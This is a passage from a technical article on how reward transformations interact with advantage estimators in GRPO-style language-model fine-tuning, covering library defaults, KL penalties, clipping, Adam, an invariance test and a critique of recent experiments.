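Programs that compute z-scores usually add a small constant $\kappa$ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\kappa} = \frac{s}{s+\kappa}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Shifts still cancel, but the factor $s/(s+\kappa)$ depends on the scale of the rewards. If the standard deviation $s$ and the constant $\kappa$ are both 0.0001, the factor is one half, so the advantages are half the size of exact z-scores. Version 0.5 of verl, another open-source training library, uses a constant of 0.000001, which would shrink the advantages in the same group by only 1%.

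The constant also helps by making advantages shrink smoothly to zero as the rewards become equal, instead of jumping. If it is 0.000001, the penalised response in the earlier example of 12 correct answers still gets an advantage of −3.18 (with a divisor of $G-1$) for a penalty of 0.1, but only −0.71 for a penalty of one millionth. An engineer could deliberately choose a larger constant to set the size below which reward differences should stop mattering. The advantages would then depend on the scale of the rewards, so the constant would have to suit the units of each reward model.

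Neither TRL nor OpenRLHF has a configuration option for this constant, so engineers have to look for it in the code. TRL's `epsilon` setting could be mistaken for this constant, but it sets the clipping range for policy ratios.

The table lists related defaults from the 2026 documentation of the three libraries.

| Setting | Hugging Face's TRL | verl's *Config Explanation* | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
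| Default advantage estimator | z-score (in the GRPO trainer) | Value network, as in PPO | Value network, as in PPO |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0 | None in the reward or the loss | 0.01, in the reward |
| Clipping range for the policy ratio | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

All three libraries let engineers turn off division by the standard deviation. In TRL, `scale_rewards` can be set to `group` to divide by the group's standard deviation, `batch` to divide by the whole batch's, or `none` to skip the division. In verl, setting `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false gives mean-centred advantages. In OpenRLHF, `group_norm` gives z-scores, `dr_grpo` gives mean-centred advantages and `rloo` gives leave-one-out advantages.

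When a group has only one response, the code in verl sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the raw reward becomes the advantage and no invariance remains. Its leave-one-out code also passes a lone reward through unchanged. verl's sample configuration draws one response per prompt, with a note to raise the number for GRPO and leave-one-out training. Forgetting to raise it would remove the baseline without causing an error.

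### Where the KL penalty goes

A program can add the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term or subtract it from the reward. This choice affects which reward transformations still leave the update unchanged.

Suppose first that the penalty is in the loss and the advantages are mean-centred. Let $J$ be the expected reward for one prompt. Multiplying that prompt's rewards by $a$ changes the direction of the update to

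$$a\,\nabla J - \beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL} = a\Big(\nabla J - \frac{\beta}{a}\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

Tripling the rewards is therefore the same as dividing $\beta$ by three and taking a step three times as long. If only one prompt's rewards triple, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward for that prompt alone.

With z-scores, rescaling the rewards changes neither term, so the invariance holds. The weight $\beta$ is then fixed in units of reward standard deviation. In reward points, the effective penalty weight is $\beta\sigma$, which Vojnovic and Yun derived for large groups. With a $\beta$ of 0.04, this effective weight is 0.075 when the standard deviation is 1.87, as in the running group, and 0.0004 when the standard deviation is 0.01. Rank advantages also keep their invariance, with $\beta$ in units of rank advantage.

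Subtracting the penalty from the reward is the older arrangement. Lambert describes how the frozen reference model computes log-probabilities for the penalty on the same text that the reward model scores, and how the combined signal then drives the update. If $k_i$ is the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities for response $i$, the combined reward is $r_i-\beta k_i$. Replacing the original reward by $ar_i+b$ gives

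$$ar_i+b-\beta k_i = a\Big(r_i-\frac{\beta}{a}\,k_i\Big)+b.$$

If the program z-scores this, the outer $a$ and $b$ cancel, but $\beta/a$ remains. Rescaling the original reward therefore still changes the strength of the penalty, so only shifts of the reward are sure to leave the advantages unchanged.

Ranking the combined reward has the same problem. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made response d much more likely than it was under the reference policy, so that $k$ is 20 for d and 0 for the others. The penalty lowers d's reward from 5 to 3, which is still the highest of the four. If the reward model's scores were ten times smaller, the combined rewards would be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and −1.5. Response d would rank last, and its GOPO advantage would change from 2 to −2, even though the order of the reward model's scores had not changed.

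Including the penalty in the reward doesn't reduce the invariance of leave-one-out advantages, because this estimator ignores only shifts anyway. Swift's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* includes it in the reward by default. For GRPO, OpenRLHF recommends adding the penalty to the loss as a separate term. Engineers who want the penalty inside the advantage can also compute z-scores or ranks from the reward alone and then subtract $\beta(k_i-\bar k)$, where $\bar k$ is the group mean. It is therefore worth checking whether a library subtracts the penalty before or after normalising.

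Some programs use a controller that adjusts $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. If all the rewards triple, the controller should eventually triple $\beta$ and restore the original balance. With a horizon of 10,000 steps and updates that count as 1,000 steps each, verl's controller changes $\beta$ by at most 2% per update, so tripling it would take at least 56 updates. The controller also can't correct for differences in reward scale between prompts, because all prompts share one $\beta$.

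An entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to keep its outputs varied, is affected by reward scale in the same way as a KL penalty in the loss. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes the bonus's strength relative to the policy-gradient term when advantages are only mean-centred, but not when they are z-scored or rank-based.

### Clipping the policy ratio

After sampling a batch, a program may update the policy several times on the same responses. GRPO and PPO then compare each token's current probability with its probability at sampling time. With $w$ for the ratio of the new to the old probability, the token's contribution to the objective is

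$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

The gradient is zero when the advantage $A$ is positive and $w$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, or when $A$ is negative and $w$ is below $1-\epsilon$. Multiplying $A$ by a positive number scales both terms in the clipped objective's minimum equally, so the same term remains the smaller one. The active branch therefore depends on the advantage only through its sign, and clipping preserves both invariance and scale equivariance.

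A transformation that changes the sign of an advantage can change which branch of the clipped objective applies. Response c in the running group has a z-score of −0.34 after squaring the rewards and 0.31 after the transform $\log(1+r)$. Suppose an earlier update has made one of its tokens 30% more likely, with $\epsilon=0.2$. Clipping removes the token's gradient under the log transform, but under squaring the gradient still lowers the token's probability, with a weight of $1.3\times(-0.34)=-0.44$.

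For the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 (apart from small numerical differences between the programs that generate and train), so clipping has no effect. By default, TRL makes one update with each set of responses. verl's sample configuration splits 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256, for four updates. Under plain gradient ascent, larger advantages in the first mini-batch would move the ratios further from 1 and cause more clipping in the next three, so the scale of the rewards could affect clipping.

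To average over tokens, some losses divide by each response's length and others by a constant or the number of tokens in the batch. These divisors don't depend on the rewards, so they preserve the invariance class.

### Gradient clipping and Adam

By default, TRL and verl scale any gradient whose norm exceeds 1 down to norm 1 before the optimiser step. This cancels a scale factor shared by all prompts if the gradient is above the limit with and without that factor, but it also makes each prompt's influence depend on the other prompts' gradients. Suppose two prompts contribute perpendicular gradients of length 0.6. Their sum has norm 0.85, so it isn't clipped. If the first prompt's contribution triples to 1.8, the norm rises to 1.90, and clipping reduces the two contributions to 0.95 and 0.32. The second prompt now has about half its previous influence, although its rewards have not changed.

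Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it moves the parameter in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

If every gradient since the start of training is three times as large, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both triple and their ratio hardly changes. Adam therefore nearly cancels a scale factor that stays constant for the whole run.

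The cancellation is inexact for three reasons:

- **The constant in Adam's denominator.** TRL's default for $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$. In a model with 4 billion parameters and a gradient norm of 0.001, a typical entry of the gradient is about $1.6\times10^{-8}$, so the constant shortens a typical step by almost 40%. At a norm of 0.1, it shortens the step by less than 1%.
- **Adam's memory.** With TRL's default settings, $m$ averages over roughly the last 10 steps and $v$ over the last 1,000. If a constant gradient suddenly triples partway through training, the steps grow to about 2.6 times their usual length within 30 steps, and they are still 1.2 times as long after 1,000.
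- **Other terms in the loss.** Adam cancels a factor only if it multiplies the whole gradient. With mean-centred advantages and a KL penalty in the loss, tripling the rewards triples only one of the two terms.

Adam can't cancel scales that differ between prompts, because it receives only the sum of the prompts' gradients. Suppose one prompt's gradient would raise a parameter by 1 and another's would lower it by 2. The sum is −1, so the parameter falls. Tripling the first prompt's rewards makes the sum +1, so the parameter rises. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ changes the size of this step but not its sign.

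Hugging Face warns that when advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, the size of updates depends on the raw reward scale and batch composition. With Adam and no KL penalty, the reward scale matters much less than the warning suggests, but batch composition still matters.

### A test with frozen responses

Instead of reasoning through every setting, an engineer can test the program directly:

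1. Save one batch of prompts and responses, with their rewards, their log-probabilities, the policy's parameters and the optimiser's state.
2. Apply a transformation to the saved rewards.
3. Recompute the advantages with the library's own code.
4. Compute the gradient of the full loss for each prompt and for the batch, then take one optimiser step from the saved state.
5. Compare the results with those from the original rewards.

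The transformations should include a different constant for each prompt, a common scale, a different scale for each prompt and an increasing function that isn't a straight line. If the program adds several rewards, the engineer should also rescale them one at a time. Repeating the test with a slightly later copy of the policy helps, because ratio clipping has no effect while every ratio is 1.

Transforming saved rewards is better than scoring the responses again, because a language model grader may give the same response a different score. *SetGRPO* (October 2026), a variant of GRPO for such graders, measures how often a second scoring reverses the direction of a group's update. This happened in 3.5% of the groups its screening rule accepted and 11.8% of those it rejected. Noise of this size could hide a failure of invariance.

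The affine check in *SetGRPO* follows most of this procedure and compares the updates as well as the training coefficients. One of its four maps leaves the rewards unchanged, as a control. The other three are $0.5r-1$, $2r+1$ and $3r-2$. The cosine similarity between old and new values was at least 0.9997 for the coefficients and at least 0.9995 for the updates. None of the maps changed which groups the screening rule accepted.

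Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it can't detect a change of size. Leave-one-out advantages would also have a cosine of 1 after the map $3r-2$, although they would be three times as large. The check in *SetGRPO* covers this gap by also plotting the differences between individual coefficients, which centre on zero. A simple number that covers both direction and size is the relative difference,

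$$\frac{\lVert g'-g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients before and after the transformation. It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if the gradient triples.

A cosine of 0.9997 corresponds to a relative difference of about 2.4% between vectors of equal length. *SetGRPO* attributes the differences to numerical tolerance, but z-scores in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic should agree far more closely. Differences this large could come from rounding the rewards to 16 bits, and their source is worth tracing. The check also applies the same map to every group, so it could not reveal a batch-wide statistic that mixes prompts. Using different maps for different prompts would reveal such a statistic.

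The pattern of a failure usually points to its cause.

| Transformation | What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different constant for each prompt | Responses in a group become tied | Clipping or rounding of raw rewards |
| Constant added to one prompt only | Advantages on other prompts change | A batch-wide mean or standard deviation that includes the constants |
| Different constant for each prompt | Only groups of one response change | No baseline for lone responses |
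| Rewards multiplied by a very small number | z-scores shrink, most of all in groups with little spread | The constant added to the standard deviation |
| Rewards multiplied by any positive number | z-scores change their proportions, or ranks change | A KL penalty, length penalty or second reward that kept its old scale |
| Rewards tripled, mean-centred advantages | Advantages triple but the gradient does not | A KL or entropy term in the loss |
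| Any | Advantages match but gradients differ | A filter or another loss term that uses raw rewards, or randomness such as dropout |
| Any | Gradients match but optimiser steps differ | A different optimiser state at the start |

A setting can determine whether a batch-wide standard deviation includes the constants. According to Swift, the standard deviation includes them under the library's GRPO option but not under its REINFORCE++ option.

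The test also needs a transformation that should change the advantages, such as squaring the rewards before z-scoring. If the advantages stay the same, the program is probably reusing stored values instead of recomputing them.

One checkpoint may not represent the whole run. As the policy's responses become more similar, their rewards can move closer together, which gives the constant in the denominator more influence. *SetGRPO* re-evaluates its screening rule on the same responses at steps 0, 100, 250 and 500. An invariance test also needs new responses at each checkpoint, because the old ones would keep their original spread of rewards.

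## What training experiments show

A test with frozen responses can show whether a change in the reward changes the update, but only a full training run can show whether ignoring that change in the reward produces a better model. Comparing two runs isolates the effect of the invariance only if everything else is the same, including the reward model, the optimiser, the size of the advantages and how far the policy moves from its starting point. None of the experiments below meets all these conditions, though some come much closer than others.

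### Pairwise updates against PPO

In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared PPO with P3O and their online version of DPO, two algorithms that are unaffected by per-prompt shifts. They trained a model with 6 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and models with 1 billion and 6 billion parameters to answer questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the starting policy every 500 gradient steps.

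On the questions, P3O reached a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence for both model sizes. GPT-4 rated P3O's answers above PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons and above the starting policy's in 69.3%.

DPO's results make it hard to attribute P3O's advantage over PPO to invariance. DPO ignores the same shifts as P3O, but on the summaries its KL divergence was 25% higher at the same reward. On the questions, the reward model scored DPO's answers above P3O's 49.5% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them only 45.4% of the time. That shortfall is about two-thirds as large as PPO's, so design choices other than invariance clearly matter. P3O also differs from PPO in other ways, such as having no value network.

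A direct test would add a constant to each prompt's rewards and rerun both algorithms. P3O's updates would stay the same, so any decline in PPO's results would measure the harm from lacking the invariance.

### Ranks against z-scores

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GOPO and GRPO, with groups of eight responses. The tasks were summarisation, chat and instruction following. For summarisation and chat, GPT-5 compared responses from the GOPO and GRPO policies at the same point in training, shown in random order. It picked the better response on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the majority decided the winner.

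The table summarises GOPO's published win rates over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

| Model size | Task | Average win rate | Range | Results at or below 50% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7B | Summarisation | 55% | 51–62% | 0 of 30 |
| 4B | Summarisation | 53% | 46–60% | 8 of 30 |
| 8B | Summarisation | 57% | 52–61% | 0 of 24 |
| 1.7B | Chat | 51% | 47–57% | 12 of 30 |
| 4B | Chat | 53% | 47–60% | 5 of 30 |
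| 8B | Chat | 53% | 46–59% | 7 of 24 |

GOPO has a modest lead on summaries, and the two methods are nearly even at many chat checkpoints. The comparison uses several generation seeds, so it accounts for randomness in sampling responses but not for variation between training runs.

GOPO also reportedly reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. The 8B model reached it at step 100 of 200 on summaries and at step 125 on chat. These earlier GOPO policies had win rates of 52% and 53% against GRPO's final policy. The validation reward comes from the same reward model that training maximises, so the judge's near-even win rates are better evidence that the policies were comparable.

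On summaries, GOPO's win rate with the 4B model averaged 57% over the first three checkpoints and 50% over the last three, which suggests that GOPO learned faster early in training. With the other two model sizes, its lead on summaries lasted to the end of training, so faster early learning can't fully explain the results.

On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, the 1.7B model trained with GOPO scored higher at earlier checkpoints. This is useful evidence because IFEval uses a program to check requirements such as a length limit or a ban on commas. However, the comparison uses each method's best checkpoint, so it is less informative about a typical point in training.

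### The size of GOPO's advantages

GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's. The z-scores in a group have a mean square of exactly 1 whenever the rewards are not all equal. For GOPO's equally spaced values, Choi and colleagues calculate

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G A_i^2 = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

assuming no ties. This is 4 in groups of two and about 1.71 in groups of eight, and it approaches 4/3 in very large groups. With eight responses, a typical GOPO advantage is therefore about 31% larger, since $\sqrt{1.71}\approx1.31$.

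Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the random part of the gradient grows in the same proportion. They use this to explain why GOPO's KL divergence rises faster, and regard it as consistent with the faster training. For a small step of plain gradient ascent, the KL divergence between the old and new policies grows with the square of the step's length, so a 31% longer gradient produces 71% more divergence.

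This matters for comparisons at equal step counts. Training of the larger models stopped when the GOPO policy reached a set KL divergence, and the GRPO policy had moved less by then. Under plain gradient ascent with small steps, multiplying every gradient by 1.31 would bring a run to the same point in 76% of the steps. Gradient size alone would then explain about half of the reported saving. The rest could come from the different spacing of the advantages, or from noise, since a small difference in reward can shift the crossing point by many steps once the reward curve flattens.

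The larger advantages should matter less with Adam, because the factor of 1.31 is the same for every prompt and Adam nearly cancels such a factor. But a KL penalty in the loss doesn't grow with the advantages, so switching to GOPO would have a similar effect to lowering the penalty weight by 24%. Gradient clipping could also make a difference. Choi and colleagues give a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with ten warm-up steps, but they don't name the optimiser or the KL weight in their account of the training. If they used Adam with little or no penalty, the spacing of the advantages is a more likely cause of the speed-up than their size.

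A simple control would multiply GOPO's advantages by $1/1.31\approx0.76$, so that the best of eight responses gets 1.53 instead of 2. If GOPO's lead disappeared, the size of the advantages was responsible. If the lead remained at equal KL divergence, the order-based values would have to be the cause.

Rank-based advantages can also be smaller than z-scores. *HumorGen* (2026), a study of training language models to write humour, computes advantages from Elo ratings, which summarise many comparisons between candidates. Its rank-based advantages run from −1 to 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.60, against 1.00 for the z-scores. Under plain gradient ascent, this smaller spread would put ranks at a disadvantage from the start. *HumorGen* initially kept z-scores because large gaps between Elo ratings can show how strong a preference is.

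### One reward model, used as scores or as ranks

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, came closer to isolating the information in the gaps between scores. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended writing with GRPO. One version of each run used a reward model's scores, and the other replaced them with equally spaced ranks from 0 to 1. GRPO normally then divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in the size of the advantages by giving them a mean square of 1 in both versions.

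The table gives the results on WritingBench, where a separate critic model judges the writing. A supervised fine-tuned version of the same model scored 70.90.

| Reward model | Trained on scores | Trained on ranks | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork, 8B | 72.88 | 73.64 | +0.76 |
| URM, 8B | 73.12 | 74.71 | +1.59 |

Ranks did better in all six writing domains with both reward models, although the margin was as small as 0.13 points in one of them. This is probably the best evidence in favour of ranks. But the table gives one result per setting and doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. The method can also re-rank responses by length, which would be a second difference between the runs if it was done here.

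The researchers' explanation is less convincing than the result. They argue that reward-model scores have no upper limit, while ranks between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the variance 1 in both cases. Outliers still affect scores and ranks differently. If one of eight responses scores far above seven near-equal ones, its z-score is about 2.65 and the others are each about −0.38. Equally spaced ranks would give the best response 1.53 and still distinguish between the other seven.

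Training with a new reward model that takes several responses together and ranks them produced a larger gain, raising the WritingBench score to 81.33. This result is little evidence about invariance, because the new model had different training data and could compare the responses directly, so it may have been better at judging writing.

On mathematics, Niu and colleagues compared their method with GRPO trained on right-or-wrong rewards. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, GRPO learns nothing from that group, while a ranking still gives the answers different advantages. Over 100 steps, an estimated 48% of the data was useful under the right-or-wrong reward, compared with 100% under the ranking model. The experiments therefore change both how much information the reward contains and how the estimator treats it.

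The ablations suggest that this extra signal matters more than the ranking's accuracy:

- **Group size.** With groups of eight, average accuracy was 54.3% for GRPO and 55.3% for the ranking method. With groups of 16, both reached 55.4%. Larger groups are less likely to contain only right or only wrong answers, so GRPO wastes fewer of them.
- **Random rankings.** On four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and the ranking model 38.0%. A control that put right answers above wrong ones but otherwise ordered them at random reached 37.5%, about 70% of the gain.
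- **Leave-one-out training.** Adding the ranking method raised the average from 36.1% to 37.1%, so the benefit is not specific to GRPO.
- **Source of the ranking.** For a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 31.3%. Converting an ordinary reward model's scores to ranks gave 31.9%, and the purpose-built ranking model gave 32.1%.

The surprising success of random rankings may be due to clipping. Niu and colleagues keep the advantage of a right answer at or above −0.001 and that of a wrong answer at or below 0.001. When every answer in a group is right, a random order therefore pushes some answers up and barely pushes any down. When every answer is wrong, it mostly pushes down. Clipping thus provides a signal about correctness in these groups that GRPO would not.

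In the earlier *Pref-GRPO* result, win rates reduced a drift towards dark images. This is further evidence against trusting large score gaps when a policy has learned to exploit the reward model. It is less informative about text, where reward models have different flaws.

### Transforms that keep the gaps

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that seems to favour keeping the gaps. The goal is to train a small student model to imitate a large teacher when only the teacher's text output is available. A critic network learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, and GRPO trains the student on the critic's scores. The critic and the student take turns learning.

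The researchers z-score each group of eight rewards, apply a signed power,

$$\hat r_i = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\,|z_i|^{\gamma},$$

and z-score the results again. With $\gamma=1$, this is ordinary z-scoring. With their usual value of 1.5, it keeps the order but widens the gaps far from the mean relative to those near it. A rank-based estimator would ignore this transform completely. They compare it with a version that replaces the scores with the quantiles of a normal distribution, according to rank. All versions go through the final z-score, so their advantages have the same mean square.

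A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 46.40 on the main test set when trained with ordinary z-scores, 46.69 with ranks and 47.36 with the power transform. The score is the student's percentage of the total points that a judge awards to its response and a reference answer.

Cui and colleagues conclude that ranks discard useful information about margins, although ranks did slightly better than the untouched z-scores, which keep all of it. Only the stretched scores did better than ranks, and stretching changes the spacing as well as using the critic's gaps. The experiments lack a control that applies a power transform to the ranks, which would change the spacing without using those gaps. The table shows the positive half of the advantages for a group of eight under three rank-based schemes, all scaled to a mean square of 1.

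| Position | Equal spacing | Normal quantiles | Normal quantiles, power 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (best) | 1.53 | 1.66 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The method in the last column concentrates the update on the best and worst responses without using the gaps between rewards. If it performed as well as the power transform of the critic's scores, the transform's benefit would come from its more selective spacing.

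There is another reason why this comparison reveals little about gaps. During training, a second loss pulled the critic's sorted scores towards the same normal quantiles. The z-scores were therefore already close to a fixed function of rank, leaving little information for the rank version to discard. Cui and colleagues also tested the power transform without this calibration:

| Critic | Student's advantages | 3B, one epoch | 1.5B, one epoch | 3B, two epochs | 1.5B, two epochs |
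|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | z-score | 48.44 | 46.05 | 48.52 | 46.37 |
| Ordinary | Power 1.5 | 48.88 | 46.44 | 48.95 | 46.69 |
| Calibrated | z-score | 47.52 | 46.40 | 49.60 | 47.38 |
| Calibrated | Power 1.5 | 50.19 | 47.36 | 50.27 | 47.70 |

With the ordinary critic, stretching the gaps added between 0.32 and 0.44 points in all four comparisons. The calibrated critic produced a gain of 2.67 points for the larger student after one epoch but only 0.67 after two, so most of the early gain came from faster learning.

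The scores at different exponents also raise doubts about the largest gain. For the 3B student, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 1.2 lifted the score from 47.52 to 50.20, but raising it further to 1.6 gave 50.14. If the rewards follow normal quantiles, the first change turns the advantage vector by about 4 degrees and the second by about 7, so it would be surprising if only the first improved the score. One unusually weak run at $\gamma=1$ would explain the pattern. The researchers repeated the judging with five seeds and found a standard deviation of only 0.03 for their method, but they used the same generated responses each time, so this doesn't measure variation between training runs.

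These results still count against a general claim that only order matters, because changing the gaps while keeping the order changed the outcome in the same direction each time. They don't show whether the original gaps were informative. The critic's task, telling a teacher from a student, also doesn't closely resemble learning from human comparisons.

### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would apply known transformations to the rewards from a single reward model and train the same starting policy with each estimator. The transformations would be adding a random constant for each prompt, multiplying by a random positive factor for each prompt, and applying one increasing nonlinear function. In the table, each letter stands for a training run, and cells with the same letter have identical advantages.

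| Reward used in training | Leave-one-out | z-score | Rank |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Original | A | B | C |
| Constant added for each prompt | A | B | C |
| Rewards multiplied by a factor for each prompt | D | B | C |
| Increasing function applied to all rewards | E | F | C |

Six runs therefore cover all twelve cells if the rest of the training program preserves each invariance. The frozen-response test can check this before training begins.

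All six runs need advantages of the same typical size. The z-scores already have a mean square of 1, and GOPO's values must be multiplied by 0.76. Dividing leave-one-out advantages by their root mean square over the batch gives them the same average size and keeps the differences between prompts. The KL penalty should be zero in all runs, or its weight and the learning rate should be tuned with the same small search for every estimator.

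Comparing D with A would measure how much arbitrary prompt scales harm leave-one-out training. Comparing F with B would measure how much arbitrary gaps harm z-score training. If F performed as well as B for several different increasing functions, the gaps would hardly matter, and ignoring them would bring little benefit.

Comparing C with B is harder to interpret because equal spacing differs from the typical spacing of z-scores. To address this, the engineer could add a seventh run and, before training, save the sorted z-scores of many groups. During training, the program would pick a saved list at random for each new group and assign its values to the responses in order of reward. These advantages would have the same size and variety of spacings as ordinary z-scores, but their gaps would contain no information about the current responses. If B performed better than this run, the reward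 model's gaps would be worth keeping. If the two performed equally well, any difference between B and C would come from the spacing.

The evaluation has to be independent of the reward model, since a policy can raise its reward without improving. People who don't know which run produced which response could compare responses to new prompts, and a program could check tasks with verifiable requirements. The runs should be compared at both equal KL divergence from the starting policy and equal numbers of steps. Most of the leads above are small, so detecting them would take many prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 53% at the usual 5% significance level, the judges would need to compare responses to about 2,200 prompts.

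The whole set of runs also needs repeating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does something similar in some of its experiments, giving each of three random seeds its own starting model, sample of preference data, reward model and trained policy. Here, all the runs within one repetition would share a reward model, and the next repetition would use a new one. Comparing the differences between estimators with the differences between repetitions could then show whether a lead of three percentage points is larger than chance variation between training runs.
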